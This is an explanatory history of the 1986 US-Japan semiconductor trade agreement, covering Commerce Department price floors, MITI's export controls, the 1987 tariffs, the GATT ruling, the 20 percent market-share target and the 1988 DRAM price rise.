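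The agreement itself contained no penalties, though either government could end it with 60 days' notice if emergency consultations failed. The threat of penalties came from American law, because Reagan had suspended the Section 301 case only for as long as Japan met its commitments. In the determination of 31 July 1986, published by the Reagan Library, he also told Yeutter to report on every round of consultations and on each year's progress in the Japanese market. The SIA would therefore have regular opportunities to argue that Japan was falling short.

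### How the Commerce Department set the price floor

In a dumping case, the Commerce Department normally took the exporter's home-market price as the fair price. If it found that a company was selling at home below cost, it could build a "constructed value" from costs instead. A later court opinion published by Justia lists the components, which include materials, general expenses and profit. The law in the 1980s required general expenses to be at least 10 percent of manufacturing cost, and profit to be at least 8 percent of manufacturing cost and general expenses combined. The International Trade Administration, which runs the department's dumping cases, later described these as fixed percentages that the department used instead of actual data.

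An illustrative example shows the effect, for a chip that costs $2.00 to make and sells in the United States for $1.70.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing cost | $2.00 |
| General expenses, at 10 percent of $2.00 | $0.20 |
| Profit, at 8 percent of $2.20 | $0.18 |
| Foreign market value | $2.38 |
| US price | $1.70 |
| Gap between the two | $0.68 |
| Dumping margin (the gap as a share of the US price) | 40 percent |

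The 40 percent margin is close to the real average for 256K and 1M DRAMs. Under a duty, the importer would pay the extra 68 cents to the US government, whereas under the agreement the Japanese company would have to charge at least $2.38. A price of $2.30 would cover all the costs in the table and leave 10 cents of profit, but the department would still call it dumping. Each company had its own FMV so that efficient producers could still undercut others. A rival that made the same chip for $1.60 could sell it for $1.90.

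Critics inside the government objected to using costs at all. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, noted that in the 64K case the Commerce Department had counted depreciation and past research as costs, although a DRAM maker in a slump has already paid for both. In the 256K case, FTC staff argued that Japan's home market was competitive and that prices there would let companies recover their costs over time, so they urged the Commerce Department to compare American prices with Japanese prices instead. If the chip in the example also sold for $1.70 in Japan, that method would find no dumping. The agreement suspended the 256K case before the final ruling was due.

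The Commerce Department issued the first FMVs in August 1986, before the formal signing, and calculated them from old production data. DRAM costs fall quickly, so the old data made the price floors too high. By late September, the American price of a 256K DRAM had risen from $2.25 to about $5, according to Hart. The increase shocked computer and electronics companies. The American Electronics Association warned that its members might have to move production overseas, and a computer makers' association asked the department to change its method.

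The SIA, which did not want a fight with its customers, helped the department get better data, and the next quarter's floors were lower. It is unclear how far prices then fell. Hart gives about $4 for a 256K chip at the end of March 1987, while Irwin gives about $2.20 at the end of 1986. They may have used different kinds of price, since long-term contract prices and one-off sale prices can differ widely.

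### How MITI tried to raise prices

MITI could not order a company to charge more or make less, but it controlled export licences. Japan required these for chips under COCOM, the system through which the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from communist countries. From November 1986 MITI also used the licence applications to check export prices. In January 1987 it cut the value above which a shipment needed a licence from 1 million yen to 50,000 yen, so small shipments needed one too. The number of applications almost doubled, and some took several months to process. GATT's *Japan* (1988), the report of a panel to which Japan explained its measures, describes them in detail.

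Japan told the panel that these delays were purely administrative and that MITI had never refused a licence over price. But until November 1987 MITI issued licences only after examining exporters' costs and prices, and Irwin reports that companies that resisted its requests could face delays. Even without a refusal, a delay of two or three months could lose an exporter the sale, because chip prices were moving quickly and buyers could go elsewhere.

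MITI also published quarterly forecasts of supply and demand, and told manufacturers it expected production to roughly match them. It did not assign quotas to individual companies, and Japanese competition law barred the companies from agreeing on quotas among themselves. According to Irwin, MITI recommended in February 1987 that companies cut output by 10 percent. Hart dates the request to mid-March, but the panel mentions a revised forecast in February that removed what MITI called "false demand", which supports the earlier date.

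These measures amounted to a cartel, an arrangement in which competitors restrict supply to keep prices up. Cartels are hard to sustain because each member gains by selling more while the others hold back. MITI's forecasts gave companies a shared idea of how much to produce, and its price reports could reveal who was undercutting the rest. Japan told the panel that monitoring helped "to stamp out suspicion among companies that others were cheating". Prestowitz, who had proposed the 256K dumping case, later called the arrangement a "government-led cartel" and found it ironic that American free-traders had asked for one. But he also thought a cartel was the logical result of their demands, since MITI had little other choice.

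The SIA accused MITI of creating artificial shortages, and said that Japan should instead require its companies to charge at least what the chips cost to make. Irwin finds this criticism baffling, because Japanese companies could not raise prices in a weak market without selling fewer chips. Micron, by contrast, said that a 10 percent cut was too small.

Compliance was slow at first. The EIAJ felt that MITI had abandoned it in the negotiations, which may explain why its members were reluctant to follow the ministry's guidance. One of the least cooperative producers was reportedly the Japanese subsidiary of Texas Instruments, an American company that the agreement was meant to help. The subsidiary resisted the output cuts and its FMV on sales to the United States.

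### Smuggled chips

The price floor applied only in the United States, so a large price gap opened between countries. According to American figures given to the panel, the contract price of a 256K DRAM in Europe was $1.88 at the end of September 1986 and $1.75 in early December. The first FMVs had meanwhile pushed the American price to around $5. Anyone who could get cheap chips into the United States without declaring their price could make a lot of money.

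Irwin repeats stories of traders who bought chips in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them into the United States by car. A car trunk supposedly held about 25,000 chips, so a price gap of $2 or so per chip could be worth more than $40,000 a trip. He doesn't estimate how many chips came in this way, and the stories are better evidence of the incentive to smuggle than of how much smuggling occurred. Companies could also legally avoid the FMV price floors. In August 1986, for example, Motorola arranged to buy unpackaged chips from Toshiba, assemble them in Malaysia and ship them to the United States.

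### From complaint to tariffs

In late October 1986, less than two months after the signing, the SIA told USTR that dumping in third countries was continuing and proposed retaliation. MITI told companies to stop, with little effect. According to Hart, the US government warned Japan in November that it would end the agreement if the dumping continued. The SIA also complained that foreign companies' share of the Japanese market had barely changed.

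At the end of January 1987 the administration gave Japan 60 days to show that it was enforcing the agreement, while the Commerce Department studied Japanese chip prices around the world. According to a White House fact sheet that Canada quoted to the GATT panel, Japanese DRAMs were selling in third countries at an average of 59.4 percent of fair value at the end of February, and EPROMs at 63.6 percent. The chip in the example, with a fair value of $2.38, would have sold for $1.41 at the DRAM average.

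Japanese officials denied that any dumping was taking place in third countries, so in March the Central Intelligence Agency lured sales agents of Oki Electric, one of the Japanese DRAM makers, into selling chips in Hong Kong below their FMVs. USTR officials then showed the invoices to the Japanese negotiators. The operation showed that Oki's agents were willing to sell below the American price floor, but Washington was treating that floor as the fair price everywhere when it legally applied only to sales in the United States. Canada pointed out to the panel that nobody had made a formal finding of dumping or injury in the other markets.

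On 19 March the Senate voted 93 to 0 for a nonbinding resolution, introduced by Pete Wilson of California, that urged the administration to force Japan to comply. The resolution did not explicitly call for retaliation. Four days later, according to Hart, the Senate Finance Committee passed one that explicitly called for it. By then the administration was preparing to retaliate. On 27 March Reagan announced 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of imports, and he imposed them on 17 April.

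Officials had argued over the amount, and the Commerce Department at one point suggested $1 billion. The final figure was $300 million, with $135 million for American companies' losses from dumping in third countries and $165 million for the lack of progress in the Japanese market. The Los Angeles Times' *Remains Adamant on Sanctions* described the tariffs as the first since the Second World War to punish Japan for trade practices that Washington considered unfair.

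The tariffs did not cover chips. American computer and electronics companies did not want to pay more for Japanese components, and Hart reports that the SIA agreed to leave chips out to placate them. The White House began with a longer list that included refrigerators and air conditioners, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Plans Stiff Tariffs on Products From Japan*. It settled on laptop and desktop computers, televisions and power tools. These tariffs hit the large Japanese electronics companies that also made chips. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1987), Reagan said that buyers could get all of these products from American or other foreign producers. Irwin agrees about all of them except laptops.

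The Reagan Library's *Determination Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (1987) gives Reagan's formal reasons. He acknowledged that Japan had taken some steps but called them inadequate. He complained that foreign companies still did not have the same market access in Japan as Japanese companies. That was a tougher standard than the agreement's text, in which both governments expected access to improve gradually over five years, and only seven months had passed. The case on dumping was stronger, since prices in third countries were well below the American figures, but Japan had promised only to monitor prices there.

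### Why Reagan eased the tariffs

After the tariffs, Japanese companies followed MITI's guidance more closely. Ministry officials were reportedly pleased in private, because the tariffs showed companies what could happen if they ignored the ministry. Irwin credits the retaliation with bringing companies into line, but its effect is hard to separate from that of MITI's own measures. MITI had tightened licensing in January and called for production cuts before the tariffs took effect. Hong Kong told the panel that its manufacturers had particular trouble getting Japanese chips in early 1987.

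In June 1987 Reagan lifted $51 million of the tariffs shortly before the annual summit of the G-7, which included Japan. The official reason was Japan's partial compliance on third-country dumping. Irwin attributes the easing to both diplomacy and the growing effect of MITI's controls. The timing suggests Reagan wanted a friendlier summit, but prices outside the United States had also begun to rise.

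In November the Commerce Department found that the dumping had stopped, and Reagan removed the remaining $84 million of the dumping tariffs. In his 4 November statement (Reagan Library, 1987), he cited better compliance and called Japan "an important trading partner and a close ally". The $165 million in market-access tariffs stayed in place. Washington had tied the dumping tariffs to a specific complaint and removed them once its own officials judged that complaint settled, so diplomacy probably affected the timing of the removal more than the decision itself.

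### The GATT case

The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had objected to the agreement within weeks of its signing. Its members bought large numbers of Japanese chips, and MITI was trying to raise their prices under an agreement those members had not signed. The Community also suspected that Japan would favour American suppliers when it bought more foreign chips. GATT's members set up a panel in April 1987, two days before the tariffs took effect.

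Other countries told the panel that the controls had raised the prices they paid for chips. Hong Kong said that the price of a Japanese 256K DRAM had risen by 20 to 50 percent in the year to July 1987. Singapore reported a rise from $1.80 before the agreement to $2.70 or more, and said that waiting times had grown from four to six weeks to as long as three months. The panel found some evidence that export prices had risen after MITI acted, but noted that demand, exchange rates and other dumping investigations also affected them.

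Article XI of GATT barred governments from restricting exports by any means other than duties, taxes or charges. Japan argued that its requests to companies were not legally binding and that the companies had chosen to export less. The panel, which reported in March 1988, replied that Article XI covered any government "measures", whatever their legal form. For requests that were not mandatory, it asked whether companies had sufficient reason to comply and whether the restriction depended essentially on government action.

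The panel found that MITI's controls met both tests. Japanese companies knew that their government had given Washington a commitment, and that MITI had enough information to identify any company that broke it. Many companies had kept selling as before between September 1986 and January 1987, before MITI tightened its controls. The panel also quoted Japan's own statements as evidence that the government was behind the restrictions. In April 1987, while trying to satisfy Washington, Japan had said that it had used guidance "to achieve production cut-backs" and adopted stricter export licensing.

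The panel concluded that the controls on sales to third countries formed a "coherent system" that broke Article XI, and that licence delays of up to three months were an illegal restriction in themselves. Japan had argued that it was only preventing dumping, which GATT condemned. The panel answered that GATT let importing countries impose duties on dumped goods but did not excuse exporting countries that restricted trade. It rejected the Community's complaint about market access because it found no evidence that Japan favoured American chips over other foreign ones.

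GATT's members adopted the report in May 1988. According to SUNS (1988), a trade news service based in Geneva, Japan's ambassador, Yoshio Hatano, disputed part of the report's reasoning but promised to bring the monitoring into line with the rules. *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring* (Raghavan 1989) reports that Hatano said in March 1989 that Japan would collect export prices only after chips had left the country. Irwin writes that Japan agreed to give up monitoring third-country sales, but Raghavan's account suggests that it gave up only the checks before export.

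The change may have mattered less than the ruling implied. *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* (Johnson, 1991), a critique for the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, argued that Japanese companies still understood that low prices abroad could bring American retaliation. In 1989 the European Community made its own agreement with Japan, which set minimum prices for Japanese chips sold in Europe.

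### Why opponents in government defended the agreement

Several agencies had disliked a chip agreement from the start, yet less than a year after the settlement the administration imposed heavy tariffs to enforce it. According to Irwin, signing the agreement shifted the debate from whether Japan's market was closed or low prices were unfair to whether Japan was keeping its word. Even officials who thought the agreement was a mistake did not want other countries to conclude that they could ignore agreements with the United States.

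Administration officials were also worried about Congress. Many members already believed that earlier agreements with Japan had failed, and another failure would have strengthened support for the trade bills that the administration was trying to stop. Agencies that had opposed the agreement therefore accepted strong measures to enforce it. Reagan's *Radio Address to the Nation on Free Trade* (1987), given days before Japan's prime minister visited the White House, presented the tariffs as a response to Japan's failure to enforce the agreement. A president who believed in free trade could defend that more easily than tariffs to protect chip makers.

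USTR withheld the secret letter about the 20 percent target from other agencies, so some officials had to defend a promise they had not seen, even though lack of progress in Japan's market became one of the grounds for the tariffs. Irwin reports that this made the other agencies deeply suspicious of USTR and the Commerce Department. The administration went ahead with the tariffs anyway. The agreement also gave the SIA a continuing reason to meet officials, because someone had to monitor Japan's compliance and the two governments would have to renegotiate when the agreement expired.

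Andrew Dick, an economist whose comment appears with Irwin's chapter, thought the industry had won less than it seemed. He pointed out that American chip buyers had got the Commerce Department to change its first price floors, and that European objections and MITI's intransigence had made the rules on third countries unenforceable. His examples are consistent with Irwin's explanation of the tariffs but limit its scope. The wish to look credible made officials enforce the agreement against Japan in 1987, but it did not stop them from changing the price floors when American companies complained, or keep the third-country controls intact after GATT ruled against them.

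## Did the 20% market-share target work?

Foreign companies had 8.5 percent of Japan's chip market just before the 1986 agreement and 31 percent when it ended ten years later. Their share first passed the 20 percent target at the end of 1992, more than a year late. American pressure probably explains much of the rise up to that point but less of the later rise, when personal computers were selling fast and American companies made many of the chips inside them. It is less certain that Japan's market was closed before the agreement, because the foreign share in the mid-1980s depends on which chips one counts.

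### Where the number came from

Based on studies it had commissioned, the SIA believed that its members would hold 24 to 40 percent of Japan's market if nothing kept them out. *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* (Bartl 1992), a law journal note, traces that range to the consultants Finan and Associates. The 20 percent target was therefore a little less than the industry thought it deserved. It was also roughly the Japanese share of the American market, and the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Absurd "20% Share Problem"* describes the demand as one for equal shares.

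American officials were reluctant to ask Japan for a numerical target because it looked like a government fixing the result of trade, and nobody could say how Japan would make private companies meet it. In January 1985 the administration considered pressing Japan to set targets for imports of manufactured goods. William Niskanen, then acting chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, recalled that he alone opposed the idea through four cabinet-level meetings. Reagan dropped the proposal after the secretaries of state and defense reminded him of his wider interests in Japan.

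Clyde Prestowitz, a former Commerce Department official, thought this reluctance crippled the chip talks. In his telling, the Japanese would say their market was open, the Americans would reply that they sold nothing there, and the Japanese would ask how much they wanted to sell. The Americans could not answer, so the two sides ended up "winking and nodding" at each other. Irwin corrects one point in this account, noting that officials discussed a number from the start because the SIA had proposed one, but only a cabinet-level official could ask Japan for it. Clayton Yeutter asked Japan's trade minister, Michio Watanabe, for 20 percent on 28 May 1986.

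### The secret letter

The two governments put the 20% figure in a side letter, which Irwin reprints. In it, Japan's government recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would hold "at least slightly above 20 percent" of Japan's market within five years. It considered that this "can be realized" and welcomed it, but said the result depended on competition, the foreign companies' sales efforts, Japanese users' buying efforts and the work of both governments. Japan's other promises added little to the public text and were mainly to "encourage" Japanese companies to buy more foreign chips.

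The letter covered all foreign companies, not only American ones, and included their factories in Japan. Bartl explains that the governments chose this wording to avoid breaking the rule that a country must treat its trading partners equally.

Keeping the letter secret let both governments deny that they had divided up a market, although the *Financial Times* had printed part of it before the talks ended. The secrecy hurt the United States more, because Japan could say that it had never guaranteed a share, while American officials were holding Japan to a text they could not show publicly. A trade newsletter published the letter in November 1988, and by 1991 American officials openly acknowledged it. In 1996, Japan's government was still refusing to confirm that the letter existed, according to Johnson's Heritage Foundation paper *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire* (1996).

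The wording supports Japan's reading, since a government that "welcomes" an industry's expectation has not promised to fulfil it. But Watanabe knew exactly what Yeutter had asked for, and a mere forecast would not have needed a secret letter. Japan's negotiators probably understood that Washington would treat the number as a promise. At a March 1991 Senate Finance Committee hearing, published as *Renewal of the United States-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, Senator John Danforth said he wanted the best lawyers available to draft the next agreement, so that nobody could argue again over whether a side letter counted.

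### The 1991 clause

The new text was public, but its terms were no stricter. Japan at first saw no need for another agreement and called any market-share figure "inappropriate". Carla Hills, the trade representative under President George H. W. Bush, had also criticised the 20 percent figure as "managed trade", in which governments set quantities or shares instead of rules. She adopted it after American chip makers and computer makers jointly proposed keeping the target and dropping the price floors. After four months of talks, Japan agreed to put the figure in the main text, and in return the United States lifted the remaining $165 million of the 1987 tariffs.

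| | 1986 side letter | 1991 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Secret | Public, in the main text |
| Share | At least slightly above 20 percent | More than 20 percent |
| Deadline | Five years | End of 1992 |
| Whose expectation | The US chip industry's | The US chip industry's |
| Japan's position | Thinks it achievable and welcomes it | The same |
| Qualification | Depends on competition and on the efforts of companies and governments | "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor" |

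Some senators had wanted tougher terms. At the hearing, Max Baucus, who chaired the trade subcommittee, said the tariffs should stay until Japan reached 20 percent. Danforth guessed that Japan was willing to pay them. Jerry Junkins, who ran Texas Instruments and testified for the SIA, agreed that the tariffs were very small compared with the markets involved, though he thought they had produced some movement at first.

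The United States therefore exchanged a weak penalty for a public target with a deadline. The tariffs had punished slow progress in Japan's chip market, which the target also covered, so the deal brought in no other issues. But the United States now had no penalty in place if Japan missed the new deadline, and the signed agreement gave it little basis for imposing one.

### The share over time

Most of the figures up to 1993 come from Irwin, and those for late 1991 come from Bartl. The later figures come from Johnson and two Los Angeles Times reports, *U.S. Offers Concession in Bid to Renew Japan Chip Accord* and *U.S., Japan Reach Accord on a New Semiconductor Trade Agreement* (1996).

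| Period | Foreign share of Japan's chip market (percent) |
|---|---|
| April–June 1986 | 8.5 |
| January–March 1987 | 9.0 |
| July–September 1989 | 13.6 |
| January–March 1991 | 13.4 |
| October–December 1991 | 14.4 |
| October–December 1992 | 20.2 |
| Mid-1993 | about 18 |
| Early 1996 | 26.2 |
| May 1996 | over 29 |
| End of July 1996 | 31 |

The foreign share rose about five points in the five years to early 1991, and then almost six points during 1992. In March 1992, the SIA's report *Headed towards Crisis* urged "immediate and decisive action". Bartl, writing at about the same time, thought that foreign companies were unlikely to reach 20 percent by December. They did, but Kaufman (1994) noted in *Chipping Away at Free Trade* that the share had been just under 20 percent in every quarter since. The jump just before the deadline and the dip after it suggest that some buyers bought foreign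 chips to meet the deadline.

### What counts as the market

The 1986 agreement did not say how to calculate the market share, so each government used a formula that suited it. As the renewal approached, Tech Monitor, a trade publication, put the American count at 13.1 percent and the Japanese count at 17.9 percent. Bartl gives Japanese figures of about 16 and 19 percent for roughly the same period. The gap between the two governments' counts was therefore nearly as large as the increase the American side had measured since 1986.

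In 1991 the US and Japanese governments divided the work of measuring the foreign share of Japan's chip market. Foreign companies would report their sales in Japan directly to the US government, and MITI would calculate the size of the whole market. Each government still published its own percentage. MITI's also counted chips that American companies made in Japan for their own use and chips that Japanese companies made for sale under an American brand. In March 1992 the American formula gave a share of 14.4 percent, while a Japanese industry representative cited 16.2 percent. The new American formula gave a higher share than the old one, by more than a percentage point in 1991, so figures from before and after that year are not strictly comparable.

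Captive production matters even more. Suppose Japan uses 100 chips, of which American companies supply 11 and Japanese companies make 25 for their own use. The American share is 11 percent of all the chips but 14.7 percent of the 75 that are for sale. Irwin gives a higher figure, "nearly 20 percent," based on the SIA's own numbers. He puts captive production at 25 percent of Japanese consumption but does not show how he used that to reach nearly 20 percent.

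Adding the sales of other foreign companies, which were worth about one percentage point in 1991, brings the share to only 16 percent. To reach 19 or 20 percent, captive production would have to be between 37 and 40 percent of consumption, or foreign sales would have to be about 14 or 15 chips in every 100. A broader count of foreign sales, like the one MITI later used, could perhaps explain the gap, but that is a guess, and 15 or 16 percent is the safer estimate.

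The correction still weakens the SIA's original complaint. Its comparison of market shares left out captive production in the United States but, according to Irwin, included it in Japan. Counting both countries the same way closes much of the gap between the American share in Japan and the Japanese share in the United States, but it does not explain why American companies did so much better in Europe than in Japan.

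### Why the share rose

The SIA said the target forced Japanese companies to change their habits. In 1991, Junkins said that without an agreement the share would have been about the same as in the previous 15 or 20 years. Kaufman describes the chart behind this view, which showed an American share of about ten percent for two decades, whatever happened to tariffs or the value of the yen.

Other figures contradict the chart. Bartl cites the economist Kenneth Flamm for an American share that peaked at 40 percent in 1974, while Johnson's 1991 critique puts it at 25 percent in the early 1970s. On either figure, American companies once held a far larger share of the Japanese market, even while Japan still had formal import barriers. Hidden protection could explain the later fall, but so could the improvement in Japanese chips. The SIA's prediction that nothing would have changed is better supported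 by the ten years before 1986 than by the twenty years before it.

Better evidence of pressure comes from which companies bought foreign chips. Some Japanese companies that did not make all their own chips, such as Sony, already bought more than 20 percent of their chips from American suppliers before 1986. The big electronics companies, which made their own chips, had the least commercial reason to buy foreign ones. MITI surveyed companies on their purchasing plans, and by the middle of 1989 five of the biggest (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba) were buying 20 percent of their chips from foreign suppliers. MITI had reportedly offered the SIA something close to this in early 1986.

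Japanese accounts also describe reluctant buying. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan quotes a purchaser at a large car maker who said he had to buy foreign chips at the government's request, even if he threw them into the ocean. Johnson reported that some companies left American chips unused in storage. Neither source gives quantities, and Japanese industry had an interest in making the target look foolish, but these stories fit the jump in late 1992.

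American companies also worked harder to sell in Japan, opening sales offices and design centres there. Japanese customers had complained that American suppliers delivered late, gave American buyers priority when chips were scarce and made little for consumer electronics, which accounted for 41 percent of Japan's chip market in 1989. Johnson cites a joint study by the two countries' industries, which found that American companies could supply only about 6 percent of what Japan's consumer electronics makers needed.

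Johnson argued in 1996 that partnerships between companies were the main reason for American success, and that they would have happened without any agreement. He counted fewer than a dozen partnerships in 1991 and more than three dozen in 1994. But he also wrote that a clause in the 1991 agreement encouraging companies to develop products together set off an "avalanche" of partnerships. If so, the agreement deserves some of the credit he gives to private business.

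Irwin says that weakness in Japan's economy helped push the foreign share past 20 percent in 1992. A recession could do this by shrinking the total market while foreign sales held steady. For that alone to lift the share from 14.4 to 20.2 percent, Japan's purchases would have had to fall by 29 percent. A few months before the share passed 20 percent, Japan's government had blamed the same weak economy for the share's slow growth.

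Irwin cites figures on sales by type of chip from the economists Fred Bergsten and Marcus Noland. For the period up to 1992, the figures largely fail to support better American products as an explanation, even though Intel was selling its fast-growing 486 microprocessor at the time. They also don't show that Japanese demand had shifted towards the kinds of chips that American companies made best.

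The product explanation is much stronger for the years after 1993. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* describes a worldwide boom in personal computers and a shift in demand away from consumer electronics, where Japanese companies led. American companies regained first place in the world chip market in 1993, with a 43 percent share. The foreign share in Japan then rose well past 20 percent, which is hard to attribute to a target that buyers had already met.

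### Was it managed trade?

Junkins denied that the target was managed trade. He called it a benchmark for checking whether Japan's market was open, and said that people tend to do "what you 'inspect' and not always what you 'expect.'" Prestowitz makes the same argument in his account of the talks, saying that without a number Japan could always claim its market was already open. The vague promises of 1982 and 1983 support their argument, because the foreign share fell back as soon as the boom ended.

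Junkins chose a figure of about 20 percent because he thought that, at that share, foreign companies would have enough chips designed into customers' products to keep their position without government help. A company can change suppliers of standard memory chips at any time, but once its engineers design a particular supplier's chip into a product, it will keep buying that chip for as long as it makes the product. He admitted that the right figure might be 25. The rise to 31 percent is consistent with his reasoning, but the computer boom would also have produced it.

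Some people who disliked managed trade came to support the target. Rod Canion of Compaq told senators that computer makers "abhor" managed trade, but then endorsed 20 percent as a measure of progress. Laura Tyson, an economist who became chair of President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers in 1993, wanted similar commitments in other industries. She argued that they would open Japan's market more effectively than broad talks about how its economy worked.

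The economist Jagdish Bhagwati called such targets "voluntary import expansions", by analogy with the "voluntary" export limits that Washington had often extracted from Japan. The name implies a criticism, because in both cases one government presses another to control what private companies do. Americans who complained about MITI's influence over Japanese companies were asking MITI to use that influence more. Irwin adds the economists' 1985 objection that the SIA could not name a current government barrier for a target to offset.

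Johnson objected that market shares are poor evidence of a closed market. In 1996 Japanese companies had 33 percent of the microprocessor market outside North America and only 6 percent within it, yet few people would have called the American market closed. His comparison is looser than the SIA's, because the 33 percent includes sales in Japan, which raise it, but it still shows that a strong local competitor can produce the same pattern as a trade barrier.

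The American government's conduct after 1992 supports the critics. In 1990 the SIA had said that the share would find its own level once it reached 20 percent, without further targets. After the share hit 20 percent, a Texas Instruments spokesman said that the industry would be happier with less government involvement, but the SIA quickly made clear that it was not giving up targets. When the share fell to about 18 percent in 1993, Mickey Kantor, Clinton's trade representative, asked for "emergency" consultations. Washington was treating 20 percent as a minimum, although both governments had agreed that it was not one. A MITI official said that the more the Americans dwelt on the fall, the surer Japan became that it would never sign such an agreement again.

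The United States did not want targets with every country. In January 1993 South Korea, facing anti-dumping duties after a complaint by Micron, offered "demonstrable and measurable results" in sales of American chips. Micron preferred the duties, so the Commerce Department turned the offer down and the trade representative's office did not pursue it. The final duties were about 7 percent or less. Irwin blames Commerce for putting Micron's wishes ahead of a deal that would also have lowered Korea's chip tariff for every American producer.

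### How the agreement ended

Kantor said in November 1995 that the agreement "has worked" but had not removed every barrier, and that he would ask Japan to renew it (*Kantor to Ask Japan for Renewal of Chip Accord*, Los Angeles Times). Japanese chip makers opposed renewal, with their government's support. European Voice (1996) reported that European officials encouraged Japan to refuse. European companies had less than 1 percent of Japan's market, and in 1992 their trade association had demanded a 5 percent target for them.

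Early in 1996 the United States gave up the numerical target, hoping to save the rest of the agreement. Charles White, a Motorola executive who led the SIA's work on Japan, wanted to avoid a long case before the World Trade Organization (WTO), which had replaced GATT in 1995. Chip makers also feared that Japan might treat 20 percent as a limit now that the foreign share had reached 26 percent. Japan still refused. The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S., Japan Far Apart in Chip Talks* (1996) that in July the two industries disagreed about whether governments should keep monitoring the share, and whether to bring other countries into a joint council before settling their own differences.

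The agreement expired on 31 July, and negotiators in Vancouver announced its replacement two days later, after a 33-hour session. The new joint statement did not mention access to Japan's market. The American and Japanese industry associations would set up a council to collect market-share figures for the two governments to review. Clinton said that this achieved his goals of "transparency and monitoring". Japan's trade minister, Shunpei Tsukahara, said that it had ended "the system of managed trade", and his officials pointed out that Japan had no obligation to respond if the foreign share fell.

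American officials said they no longer needed a target with the foreign share at about 30 percent. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times that since the creation of the WTO, the United States could no longer impose tariffs like those of 1987. Both reasons probably mattered, but officials had asked to renew the agreement when the share was already 26 percent, which suggests they would have kept more of it if they could. Flamm, who had recently left the Clinton administration, thought Japan made even its small concessions in Vancouver partly because Micron was threatening another dumping complaint.

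The council first met in Hawaii in 1997, with European and Korean associations as members alongside the American and Japanese ones. The Taiwanese and Chinese associations joined later.

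## Who gained from the agreement, who paid, and how did chip buyers get it changed?

Japanese chip makers probably gained more from the 1986 agreement than the American companies that had lobbied for it. When memory chip prices jumped in 1988, Japanese companies made most of the world's DRAMs, and Texas Instruments and Micron were the only American companies still making them for sale. Computer makers paid the higher prices. They had no effective lobby until 1989, but in 1991 they got the Commerce Department's price floors for Japanese chips removed.

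### The price rise of 1988

The price of a 256K DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, according to Irwin, though DRAM prices usually fall steeply as a chip gets older. Buyers without long-term contracts fared much worse, because spot market prices roughly quadrupled in the first months of 1988, as Flamm (1993) reports in *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy*. Some American computer companies had to cut production or raise their own prices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Make Memory Chips in U.S. Fails*.

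Irwin thinks the main cause was demand from a computer industry that was growing fast again, and that Japanese production limits made things worse. Flamm lists three possible causes and says they could have worked together. Chip makers may have misjudged how much demand would grow and how quickly their factories would improve. The Japanese government had pressed companies to cut output and investment in 1987. Or the companies may have deliberately held back supply to earn more.

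The timing helps separate the effects of demand and production limits on prices. Under pressure from MITI, Japanese companies cut output in the first half of 1987. By the end of that year, demand had recovered and factories were running close to capacity, so limits on output hardly mattered and limits on investment mattered more. MITI reportedly kept guiding companies' investment into 1988, and a new factory took a year or more to open and up to another year to reach mass production. The recovery in demand therefore explains why prices started to rise, and the earlier guidance helps explain why supply could not catch up. Neither Irwin nor Flamm estimates how much of the rise each caused.

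Long-term prices in Japan barely changed while American prices rose sharply, a difference that demand alone does not explain. Japanese producers described guidelines, in place by late 1987, on how much to export to each region. Some of the gap would probably have appeared without the guidelines, because Japanese suppliers tended to serve their oldest customers first in a shortage.

The price floors did not cause the high DRAM prices of 1988. The Commerce Department kept the floors confidential, so Flamm reconstructed them from cost reports in which each company could disguise its true figures by up to 20 percent. He found that American contract prices for 256K chips were well above the floors from late 1987 to late 1989. The floors also covered EPROMs, but Irwin found no comparable jump in EPROM prices. American companies had never stopped making EPROMs, so Japanese companies had much less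 power over EPROM supply than over DRAM supply.

### Was there a cartel?

Many American chip makers said the shortage proved they had been right about Japan. David Yoffie, a Harvard professor who later joined Intel's board, argued in 1988 that such shortages happen when a country lets dumping destroy its own suppliers. Analysts working with the SIA said Japanese companies had begun to coordinate production cuts in 1985, before the agreement existed.

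Flamm disputes their chronology. Hitachi, NEC and Toshiba announced export cuts in July 1985, just after a leading politician in Japan's governing party urged chip makers to restrain themselves, and most of the American companies left the DRAM business after that. In 1981, NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu had tried to limit production without political pressure, but Oki and Mitsubishi raised their output within months and the attempt collapsed.

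The evidence of private collusion is better for 1989. Demand was weakening and the government had given up most of its open controls, yet companies ran their factories well below capacity and American prices stayed above the floors. Flamm asked an executive in Tokyo why he did not cut prices to sell more. The executive pointed through the window to a rival's headquarters and said his neighbour would cut prices too. His answer could reflect ordinary caution in an industry with few sellers. But Flamm also spoke to someone who had attended informal meetings where managers from the big companies had printouts of one another's output and capacity.

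One anonymous witness cannot settle the matter. But the agreement had accustomed the companies to reporting their costs and output, which is the kind of information a cartel needs, and to being told by MITI how much to produce. Flamm's conclusion that the agreement at least helped Japanese companies start dividing the market among themselves seems fair.

### Who gained

Market analysts estimated that Japanese companies made $1.2 billion in profit on 1M DRAMs in 1988. Bown adds that some of them spent the extra money on research and equipment for the next generation of chips. If so, a policy meant to protect American companies from Japanese competitors helped pay for those competitors' next products.

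The American gains went mostly to two companies. DRAMs brought in as much as 60 percent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988, and Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. Micron had started the dumping cases, while Texas Instruments had been reluctant to confront Japan. Other American chip makers may have benefited a little. Hughes, Lenway and Rayburn, in a study that Irwin cites, found that shares in companies that made chips for sale rose unusually on several important announcement days in 1986 and 1987. Those increases reflect what investors expected, not what the companies later earned.

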